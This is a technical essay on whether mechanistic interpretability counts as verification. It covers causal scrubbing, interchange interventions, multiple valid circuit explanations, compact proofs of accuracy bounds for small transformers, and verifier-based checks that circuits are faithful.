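In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D records whether either check succeeded. The third number and another component, C, are irrelevant. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. D's activations should also be interchangeable, but B's need not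 be, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C's activation can come from any input.

The procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output.
2. For each part that the hypothesis treats as important, pick another input at random from those on which the interpretation gives that part the same value.
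3. Move back to the parts that feed into it and repeat, with new inputs each time, until the network's own inputs are reached.
4. For the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, average the performance over many runs, and compare it with the original network's.

On the scale that Redwood Research used, 100% means that the scrubbed network performs as well as the original, and 0% means that it performs only as well as the original does when the labels are randomly shuffled. The team first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A hypothesis about which heads matter recovered 88% with one set of details about how some of them work, and 84% with another. With both sets it recovered only 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and can be wrong in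 more ways. The team then tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered 35%. After the team allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information, the account recovered 86%.

Nobody knew how good these numbers were. In a comment a few months later, the team said its biggest regret about the project was having thought it knew how to interpret the scores. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the IOI paper and the post on causal scrubbing, later said the method had mainly contributed negative results. It had shown that induction heads were less simple than many people claimed, and it gave mediocre results for the IOI circuit. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. The team stopped working on interpretability. Others disagreed about how much this proved. One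 commenter had found that the accepted explanation of a small model for modular arithmetic held up well, and another worried that causal scrubbing was too strict a test of whether something counts as a circuit.

A high score can be misleading. The method can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset, so a researcher could mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components whose effect is harmful on the chosen inputs, such as the IOI heads that push against the right answer. Redwood Research states that the method does not guarantee the rejection of a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in important ways. The team accepts that later arguments could overturn explanations of this kind.

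### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a general theory of what these experiments test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Changing a variable in the algorithm must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the network and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms. The paper describes ablation, patching and causal scrubbing within this framework.

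Researchers test for this with interchange interventions. An example uses the two-input network from the start, with its inputs limited to 0 and 1. Its neurons are h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its output h₁ + h₂ is the XOR function, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. One candidate algorithm computes A ("only x₁ is 1") and B ("only x₂ is 1") and returns "A or B". The researcher matches A to h₁ and B to h₂, and interprets any network output of at least 1 as "yes".

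She then picks a base input, say (0, 0), and a source input, say (1, 0). In the algorithm, she sets A to its value on the source input and leaves everything else as it is on the base input, which changes the answer to "yes". In the network, she sets h₁ to its value on the source input. The output becomes 1, which matches the algorithm's answer.

A rival algorithm might compute "exactly one of A and B". It gives the same output as the first algorithm on all four inputs, because A and B are never both true, so ordinary testing can't distinguish the two. An interchange intervention can distinguish them by taking A's value from the run on (1, 0) and B's from the run on (0, 1), so that both are true. The first algorithm then outputs "yes" and the rival "no". The network outputs 2, which counts as "yes", so the rival is wrong about the mechanism.

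Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. With four possible inputs, the researcher can try every combination, and a perfect score proves that the two agree under all such interventions. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so she has to test a sample.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even an exhaustive test may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then searched every circuit and every place an algorithm might be. They counted two explanations of the same behaviour, found by the same method, as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They tried only two candidate algorithms in the interchange test, and both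 scored perfectly in several places. When they started from circuits instead, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and each had several valid interpretations. Sampling error can't account for these results because the search was exhaustive.

Preferring the simplest explanation that passes the tests may not narrow the choice to one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remain after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimality. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps two equally small explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. This can happen in the model with two identical parallel circuits, where there is no reason to identify one circuit rather than the other as the mechanism.

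Two papers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The discovery algorithm returns circuits with different but functionally interchangeable parts. On this view, the circuits are samples from one larger mechanism, and a researcher who finds any of them has learned how the model performs the task, though not exactly which parts are responsible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies the analyst's choices, using only defensible ones, and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. It concerns explanations filed as evidence rather than published as research. If it is right, two competent analysts could submit conflicting accounts of the same system, and the usual tests would not show which one to believe. Both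 results may hold, since changing the inputs differs from changing the analysis, but the second is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single analyst's report.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart, and claim only what those explanations have in common. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. New kinds of intervention may likewise separate explanations that now seem equivalent. Méloux and colleagues discuss another option, which is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people change it.

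Formal verification doesn't have this problem, because different proofs of the same bound establish the same statement and can all be valid. Incompatible explanations of a network can't all be true, even if they pass the same tests.

### A term that the tests miss

The explanation may also be wrong about the behaviour itself. Suppose that the small network had a third neuron:

y = |x| + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999)

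The new term is zero until x passes 0.999, then rises steeply. At x = 1 it adds 1 to the output, so y is 2.

A researcher who tests the network on 100 inputs drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 will probably never see this happen. Each input has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being above 0.999, so the chance that none of them is above it is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. In that case, she will find that y equals |x| every time and that the third neuron is never active.

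Ablation won't help her much. The new term averages 0.00025 over the whole range. If she replaces the term with this average, the output changes by 0.00025 on 99.95% of inputs, and the average output doesn't change. Her two-neuron circuit accounts for about 99.8% of the variance in y. Resampling ablation would almost always replace a zero with another zero. If she used causal scrubbing to explain the network's average output, the hypothesis that the third neuron is irrelevant would get a perfect score, because the average of a sum is the same whether or not its terms come from the same input.

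But y exceeds 1 for almost every x above 0.999, including x = 1, so a sound verifier could not certify the claim that y never exceeds 1.

Larger samples help, but the number of inputs needed grows as the region where the network misbehaves shrinks. About 6,000 random inputs would give the researcher a 95% chance of including one that activates the new term. If the term were 1,000,000·ReLU(x − 0.999999), she would need about six million for the same chance. If the network had ten inputs and misbehaved only when all ten were above 0.999, each random sample would have about a 1 in 10³³ chance of revealing the problem. She could do better by deliberately testing extreme values, but she would be guessing where the problem might be.

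An interpretability researcher who looked at the weights of a network with three neurons would notice a weight of 1,000, and a complete explanation of the network would include the third neuron. The weakness is therefore in the tests rather than in the aim of explaining a network. But the IOI researchers could not tell from GPT-2 small's weights what it does on every sentence, and they relied on averages over sentences they had generated. The failures that worry people like Casper appear only on very unusual inputs, so they contribute almost nothing to an average.

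### Is interpretability itself a form of verification?

Some people may still think that interpretability deserves the name of verification. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A trained network is a program that we know completely.
2. To show what a program computes by analysing it is to verify it.
3. Mechanistic interpretability shows what trained networks compute by analysing them.

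If all three are true, mechanistic interpretability is a form of verification.

Geiger and colleagues observe that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, because the weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But people do not understand the principles behind this behaviour.

It is harder to accept that analysing a program amounts to verifying it. An analyst who takes apart an unfamiliar program and works out that it compresses files hasn't verified it, because she had no specification to compare it with and may not have considered every file. A defender of the argument could answer that the explanation can serve as the specification. For the network with two neurons, "the output is |x| for every x between −1 and 1" is precise and can be proved in two lines, so explaining that network does amount to verifying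 it.

If we turn the IOI circuit's algorithm into a specification, it would be that in every sentence the templates can generate, the model prefers the name that isn't repeated. A verified property can't have exceptions, and the model prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of these sentences, so the specification is false and a verifier would return a counterexample. These exceptions don't refute the explanation, because Wang and colleagues offered it as an account of what the model mostly does.

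Researchers usually test mechanistic explanations on samples. Reported results include 87% of the logit difference on generated sentences, 86% of the performance on a chosen set of texts, and agreement on randomly selected interventions. Such results support a hypothesis about what a network computes on inputs like the ones tested, but they don't show what it computes on other inputs.

Defenders can reply that interpretability researchers use "verify" in a wider sense, much as engineers do when they say they have verified a part by inspecting it, measuring it or running it on a test bench. Wang and colleagues write that the field aims to "discover, understand, and verify the algorithms that model weights implement", and they introduce one set of experiments as a way to verify a hypothesis about the name mover heads. Interpretability researchers do verify things in this sense, but all experimental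 scientists check their hypotheses, and that is no reason to call the work "formal" verification.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the practice better when they call interpretability a natural science, although it studies artificial, formal objects. A neural network is a mathematical function, but the people who study it are mainly interested in why it generalizes in one way and not another, rather than in proving theorems about it. They observe, form conjectures and try to refute them. Mathematicians do something similar when they check a conjecture on millions of numbers before anyone has a proof.

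Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, change one, and run the same input again, with exact measurements and perfect reproducibility. Biologists can't do the equivalent with the cells of an animal. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure can be held to the highest standard of experimental falsification. But failing to falsify a claim doesn't prove it, however precise the measurements.

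Because a neural network's weights define exactly what it does on every input, a researcher who has formed a hypothesis by experiment can, at least in principle, go on to prove it, an option biologists don't have.

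## Using an explanation to prove a bound on accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer by experiment, then used what they had learned to prove that it gives the right answer on at least a certain share of its inputs. The network is small enough that running it on every possible input would also establish its accuracy, but they wanted to know whether understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible.

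### The theorem and its two parts

The theorem has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, f scores the network's output, and E stands for the average over a stated distribution of inputs. The score can be any measure that people can specify precisely. In this paper it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely, so the theorem states that the network's accuracy is at least b. Unlike the specifications that verifiers usually handle, a claim of 95% accuracy allows for some wrong answers.

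The proof consists of a mathematical argument Q and a record of running a computation C. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q shows that, for any network of the same design, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The researchers run C on a trained network to get the lower bound b. Q is short compared with the record of the run, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

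C could return 0 every time, which would be a valid proof with no computation, but the bound would be useless. C could also run the network on every input and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. Any proof in between skips some of the network's computation, and to remain valid it has to assume the worst about whatever it skips.

Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained parts with the values that do the most harm, rather than with zeros, averages or resampled activations. In the network y = |x| + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999), mean ablation of the last term changed almost nothing, so a researcher could have dismissed the term. Pessimal ablation sets it to 1, the largest value it can take, which gives the bound y ≤ 2. This bound is true, and it shows that the neuron behind this term might matter.

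### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The main experiment uses 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences per network, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ones. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

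The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, so a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49 and the others are much smaller, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. Each number then raises its own logit in proportion to its share of attention, so the largest number usually ends up with the highest logit.

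They supported this account with the usual kinds of evidence. The scores barely depend on which number comes last, even though the head computes them from the last position. They also barely depend on position, and average accuracy was 99.93% when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. A direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head also contributes little. The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network, then checked it against summary statistics for all 151.

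### Reducing the number of cases

The brute-force proof does not use this account and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. The next proof is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, which is 64 here. It relies on the separation between the head and the direct path, and on the finding that position matters little.

The proof starts from the fact that the head's output is an average weighted by attention, so it cannot be larger than the largest value being averaged. This fact alone allows a worst case in which all the attention goes to the most misleading number in the sequence. A bound based on that case would be 0%, because a network that gave no attention to the largest number would always be wrong. The proof therefore also had to use the fact that the weights depend on the numbers in the sequence.

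In the sequence (12, 30, 50, 20), the largest number is 50, the final one is 20, and the other two are 12 and 30. If changing the 30 to a 12 lowers a wrong answer's logit relative to the logit for 50, then changing the 12 to a 30 raises it, and vice versa. For that wrong answer, the original sequence therefore lies between (12, 12, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20) in difficulty, so one of these is at least as hard for the network as the original. If the network answers 50 to both, it must also answer 50 to the original.

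The paper calls this a convexity property. It means C only has to check "pure" sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the final one, and one other. The order of the numbers matters slightly, so the proof assumes the worst-case order and bounds the effect of position separately.

This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. C also precomputes five tables, including how much attention each number draws and what the head copies from it, so each case takes very little extra work. The total is about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

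C then counts the sequences that the pure cases guarantee the network answers correctly. Suppose the largest number is 50, the final one is 20, and the other two smaller numbers can be anything from 0 to 49. If the network passes every pure case in which the third number is at most 47 but fails for 48 and 49, C counts as correct all sequences in which both other numbers are at most 47. The 50 can be in any of three positions, so there are 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 of these out of 7,500. C counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may answer many of them correctly. Because C undercounts correct answers in this way, the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31% for networks whose actual average is 99.92%.

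### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

A sub-cubic proof cannot go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to rely more heavily on the explanation. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the proof can group together all those that are at least a certain gap, such as 4, below it. It then combines the most attention any of them could attract with the most harmful output any of them could produce, even if no single number does both. Sequences with a number inside the gap count as wrong. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this step alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as wrong.

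Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof. The search doesn't count towards the length of the proof that uses the gaps, because someone checking that proof can use the list of gaps without repeating the search.

Treating quantities separately weakens a bound, as it did with interval bounds for the two-neuron network. The researchers recover some of the loss with the mean+diff trick. Suppose one term is roughly y and another is roughly −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but minimizing them separately gives about 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so the bound is about −10. The researchers instead move the part that depends on y from one term to the other before minimizing, so that it cancels. Without this trick, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

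Other proofs simplify the network's tables. The table of attention scores has an entry for every pair of numbers, but a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of it. A low-rank proof computes the effect of the main patterns exactly and bounds the rest. The table below gives the averages that Gross and colleagues report over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions (a measure discussed later) rounded to powers of 2.

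| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention scores, cruder error bound | 28.4% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
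| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Attention scores without multiplying out the matrices | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The bound of 0.0003% amounts to about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. The low-rank proofs don't save operations on networks this small. They slow the growth of their part of the calculation as networks get larger, but the researchers found no comparable shortcut for the copying step, which still takes most of the computation.

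The advantage over brute force is much greater for longer sequences. The researchers trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. There are about 10³⁶ possible sequences of 20 numbers, and they estimate that running a network on all of them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took account of every possible sequence in less than two minutes, and gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20.

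### Whether the bound measures understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies to find out how proof length relates to understanding. They measured what a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values one would still have to look up to reproduce the network's behaviour, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it requires all 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof requires only the entries in the five tables, about 2¹⁴. The measure is rough, since even this figure is larger than the number of weights in the network.

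Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, a correlation the researchers call suggestive. Consistent with this, they could not shorten the copying step, apparently because they did not understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. They also learned from a successful proof that the direct path's contribution barely depends on the final number, since replacing it with its average over all final numbers hardly changed the bound. But they acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

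Across all 102 strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds, because any simplification throws away detail. But among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter when the explanation fit the network better. For example, proofs that treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern gave tighter bounds for networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern. With the simplest of these strategies, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks, and for 22% to 42% in networks trained on longer sequences.

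Researchers could use such a measure to compare explanations, and perhaps to search for them automatically. In *Compact Proofs*, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) ask whether people could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for finding mechanistic explanations if they had very capable AI tomorrow. A proved bound would help, because a person could accept it without trusting the system that proposed the explanation. Episode 40 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025) introduces the work as a test of whether interpretability works.

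However, the bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Two proofs rely on the explanation's claim that the direct path contributes very little. One certifies 57 sequences, and the other certifies 63.3% of all sequences because it uses a better inequality for the error. The better inequality arguably reflects more understanding, since it uses an additional fact about the weights. But a researcher who gets a poor bound cannot tell from the number alone whether she misunderstood the network or chose a loose inequality.

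### Errors that compound

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. In the network they examined most closely, they removed the leading patterns from each matrix. The product of the four remainders changes the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. This is small, because increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7 (the 1.24 mentioned earlier is this figure after the network divides by √32).

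The difficulty is to prove that it is small without multiplying the matrices, since avoiding that multiplication is the point of the shorter proof. The researchers tried several ways to bound the same quantity:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Actual value | under 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then bound the result by its largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Bound each matrix by its largest singular value, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
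| Bound each matrix by its Frobenius norm, then multiply the bounds | 2,732 |
| Best result with a method based on differences within rows | 5.67 |
| The same method applied to one matrix at a time | 97 |

The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm both measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm takes less computation but is usually larger. An error bound of 2,732 is equivalent to a difference of about 390 between two numbers. The numbers only range from 0 to 63, so with this bound the proof can't show that the head attends more to larger numbers.

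These bounds are loose because the remainders look like random noise, and random errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can give a reason why the errors don't add up in the same direction. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to around 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. Each further multiplication can widen this gap. This happened within the attention scores of a one-layer network, and large language models have many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand of why such errors stay small.

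If they are right, better interpretability alone would not solve the problem. They describe their difficulties with proofs as difficulties in understanding networks, which seems right for the copying step but less convincing for noise. In his slides, Gross observes that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asks, "Do we even want an explanation of it?" A researcher might reasonably say no. Her explanation could then contain everything she wanted to know about the network and still give a useless bound. One possible response is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has pursued this approach.

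### What the researchers proved and what they computed

The paper describes its results as formal proofs. It presents Q as ordinary mathematics for human readers, with a detailed argument for the cubic proof but only sketches for some of the theorems behind the sub-cubic ones. C was run as a normal program and its code is published, but the paper does not include the records of those runs that would complete the proofs. The software it lists includes no proof assistant, such as Lean.

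Rounding leaves another gap, because Q concerns exact real numbers, whereas C and the networks use floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex had a similar weakness. Closing the gap would require proving limits on the rounding error in both the network and the computation of the bound. Gross and colleagues think existing methods should be able to do this, but they left it for future work. Their other description of their proofs, "computer-assisted", is more accurate because a user still has to trust the mathematics, the code and the arithmetic, even though the specification is precise and the argument accounts for every input.

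A proof may be unnecessary if all that matters is average accuracy under a known distribution, because sampling gives a closer estimate. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random sequences would almost certainly give an estimate within a tenth of a percentage point of the true figure, whereas the proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least 95.31%.

Unlike sampling, C certifies whole groups of sequences, such as the 6,912 in the example above, and the network answers every sequence in a certified group correctly. Gross and colleagues point out that they can therefore bound the accuracy for any other distribution over the same inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that come from certified groups, so it is zero if an adversary sends only sequences from outside them. For the certified groups, the result is formal verification in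 the usual sense, apart from the gaps just described, because it rules out any counterexample.

### When the explanation is wrong

Q applies to every network of the same design, whatever it has learned, so it does not assume that the head attends to larger numbers or copies them. The researchers used these findings to decide which quantities C should compute exactly and which it could replace with a worst case. The bound would still be valid if the findings were false.

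Suppose someone ran the cubic computation on a network that had learned to output the smallest number instead of the largest. The explanation would be completely wrong for that network, which would give the right answer only for the 64 sequences in which all four numbers are equal. Since Q guarantees that C never overstates the accuracy, C would have to return a bound of at most 64 in 16.8 million, which would be correct but almost useless.

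*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A wrong explanation can weaken this bound but cannot push it above the network's true performance, a guarantee that causal scrubbing does not give.

The researchers used interpretability to find the explanation, relying on experiments on one network and summary statistics for the rest. The explanation guided the proof, but the proof uses none of that evidence, and the researchers still had to justify every step. A tight bound doesn't prove that the explanation is correct, since brute force gives the tightest bound without any explanation. A proof that is both short and tight is better evidence, because it is hard to see how anyone could write one without having found some real structure in the network.

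### Networks with MLP layers

The networks in the original paper had no MLP layers. Later work studied networks that do, mostly using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers had already studied this task closely and had a readable algorithm for how a one-layer transformer does it. But according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they had not explained how the MLP layer produces the values the algorithm uses. One earlier study described the layer's behaviour by going through every input, which is the interpretability equivalent of a brute-force proof.

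*Modular addition without black-boxes* proposes that the layer carries out numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces that the neurons supply. The terms in such a sum follow a pattern, so a proof can bound the difference between the sum and the exact integral without considering every neuron on every input. The goal was a useful bound that could be computed in time proportional to the number of weights, which is roughly the time it takes to read each weight once.

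In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that had learned the operation of a finite group, a generalization of modular addition. They argue that earlier interpretations did not fully explain the networks' behavior, and offer a more complete one. A proved bound should be most useful in disagreements like this, since each side can turn its explanation into a proof and compare the bounds on the same weights.

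A theorem can also be about an idealized network instead of a trained one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies MLPs that learn modular addition and constructs idealized versions of them from square and cosine waves. It proves that three such constructions almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This shows that the proposed algorithm can work, which supports it as an explanation. But a trained network has a finite number of neurons, and its weights only approximate the ideal waves. A guarantee for that network would require bounding the worst-case effect of every deviation, which runs into the same problem of compounding errors.

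Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. They expect the answer to depend largely on whether interpretability scales, because such a proof needs a detailed and faithful explanation.

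## Proving that an explanation is faithful

Gross and colleagues proved theorems about a network's accuracy, using an explanation of the network to help find the proofs. Researchers can also prove that the explanation itself is faithful, meaning that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network on every input in a stated region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, shows how to do this with an ordinary neural network verifier.

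### Agreement throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan define two properties that a circuit can have. Write f(z) for the network's output on an input z, and c(z, a) for the circuit's output when the components outside the circuit have the activations a. A circuit is input-robust on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

|c(z, a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where a stays fixed. The experiments set a to zero, so the property amounts to a zero ablation that has to work on every input in Z. The region usually consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs.

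The second property deals with the choice of replacement values, which can change the result of an ablation. Let A(Z) be the set of activations that the excluded components can take when the network runs on inputs in Z. A circuit is patching-robust at a chosen input x if

|c(x, a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a in A(Z)

Here the input is fixed and the replacement values vary.

In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), suppose the circuit is the first neuron. If the input region Z runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the second neuron is always zero, so the circuit is input-robust with any tolerance. If Z runs from −0.2 to 0.6, the circuit outputs 0 at x = −0.2, where the network outputs 0.2, so it fails to be input-robust with any tolerance below 0.2. It is also not patching-robust at x = 0.6 for the same region and tolerances, because replacing the second neuron's activation with its value at x = −0.2, which is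 0.2, would raise the output from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Comparing two networks with one query

A standard verifier analyses one network, but these properties compare a network with a part of itself. The researchers solve this with a siamese encoding, which joins the network and a copy of it into one larger network. In the copy, the components outside the circuit have constant activations. Both halves receive the same input, and the combined network outputs both results. The verifier then looks for an input in Z on which the results differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is input-robust.

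For patching-robustness, the two halves receive different inputs. The full network runs on z, which can be anything in Z, while the circuit runs on x. Extra connections copy the activations of the excluded components from the full network into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both properties at once.

This method would catch the term that sampled tests missed in y = |x| + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999). Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit without the third neuron matches the network to within 0.1 for all x between −1 and 1. A complete verifier would return a counterexample such as x = 1, where the network outputs 2 and the circuit outputs 1.

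### Four grades of minimality

Every network is a faithful circuit of itself, so a faithful circuit explains little unless it is also small. "Minimal" can mean several things, and the paper illustrates them with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Identical components cancel in pairs, so the output always equals x₂. In this example, a circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

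| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component makes it unfaithful | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it unfaithful | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

By the paper's definitions, the circuit with v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The paper instead uses it as its example of the weakest grade and describes it as not minimal in any stricter sense. The full set of six is a better example of that grade, because removing v₆ does not change the output.

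The main algorithm in the paper is greedy. It starts with the whole network, goes through the components once, and removes each one it can while keeping the circuit faithful. The result is always faithful, but it may be much larger than necessary. In the XOR network, the algorithm removes only v₆ and keeps the other five components, no matter what order it tries them in, although v₁ alone would be faithful. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but it would not help here, because the unnecessary components have to be removed in pairs.

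If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the greedy algorithm has a stronger guarantee: a single pass always produces a subset-minimal circuit. If a smaller circuit inside the result were faithful, every larger circuit containing it would be too, so the algorithm would have removed the extra components when it reached them. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, where v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂.

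Hadad and his co-authors prove that faithfulness is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is a state that some single input could produce. The last condition is hard to meet. In y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), no input makes both neurons active, so no input can produce the state that combines the active neuron from x = 0.5 with the active neuron from x = −0.5. Networks with several layers will usually fail the condition too, because later activations depend on earlier ones. The minimality experiments meet the first two conditions, but the theorem requires all three.

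### The cost of finding a small circuit

Each test of faithfulness is a separate verification query, and such queries are NP-hard. Stronger forms of minimality require more queries. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham introduced quasi-minimal circuits and showed that a binary search can find one with a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size. For a network with 72 components, the binary search needs at most seven tests, a single greedy pass needs 72, and repeated greedy passes could need as many as 2,628.

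Finding the smallest circuit is even harder, because a network with 34 neurons has about 17 billion possible circuits, too many to verify one by one. The paper offers a shortcut based on blocking sets, sets of components whose removal makes the network unfaithful to its original behaviour. Suppose a network needs neuron A and at least one of two backups, B and C. Then A is one blocking set, and B and C together are another. Any faithful circuit must include at least one neuron from each set, so the smallest circuits are A with B and A with C.

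Choosing the fewest components that include at least one from every blocking set is an NP-complete problem, though modern solvers often handle it well in practice. The verifier also has to find the blocking sets, which took thousands of queries per image even when the search covered only sets of up to three neurons in a 34-neuron network. An incomplete list of blocking sets gives only a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. The greedy algorithm sometimes found a circuit of exactly that size, which would prove it the smallest possible if faithfulness were monotonic in those cases.

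### Results on small vision networks

The experiments use α,β-CROWN on four networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), one traffic signs (GTSRB) and one small photographs (CIFAR-10). The fourth, TaxiNet, uses pictures of a runway to estimate a value for steering an aircraft. The components are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. A filter detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image.

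The researchers looked for a separate circuit for each batch of three images, with at least 100 batches per network. They ran two versions of the greedy algorithm. The sampling-based version tested each removal on the three images, while the certified version used the verifier to check every image in small neighbourhoods around them. They then ran the verifier on the sampling-based circuits to see whether those were input-robust too.

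| Network | Components | Sampling-based circuit | Certified circuit | Sampling-based circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

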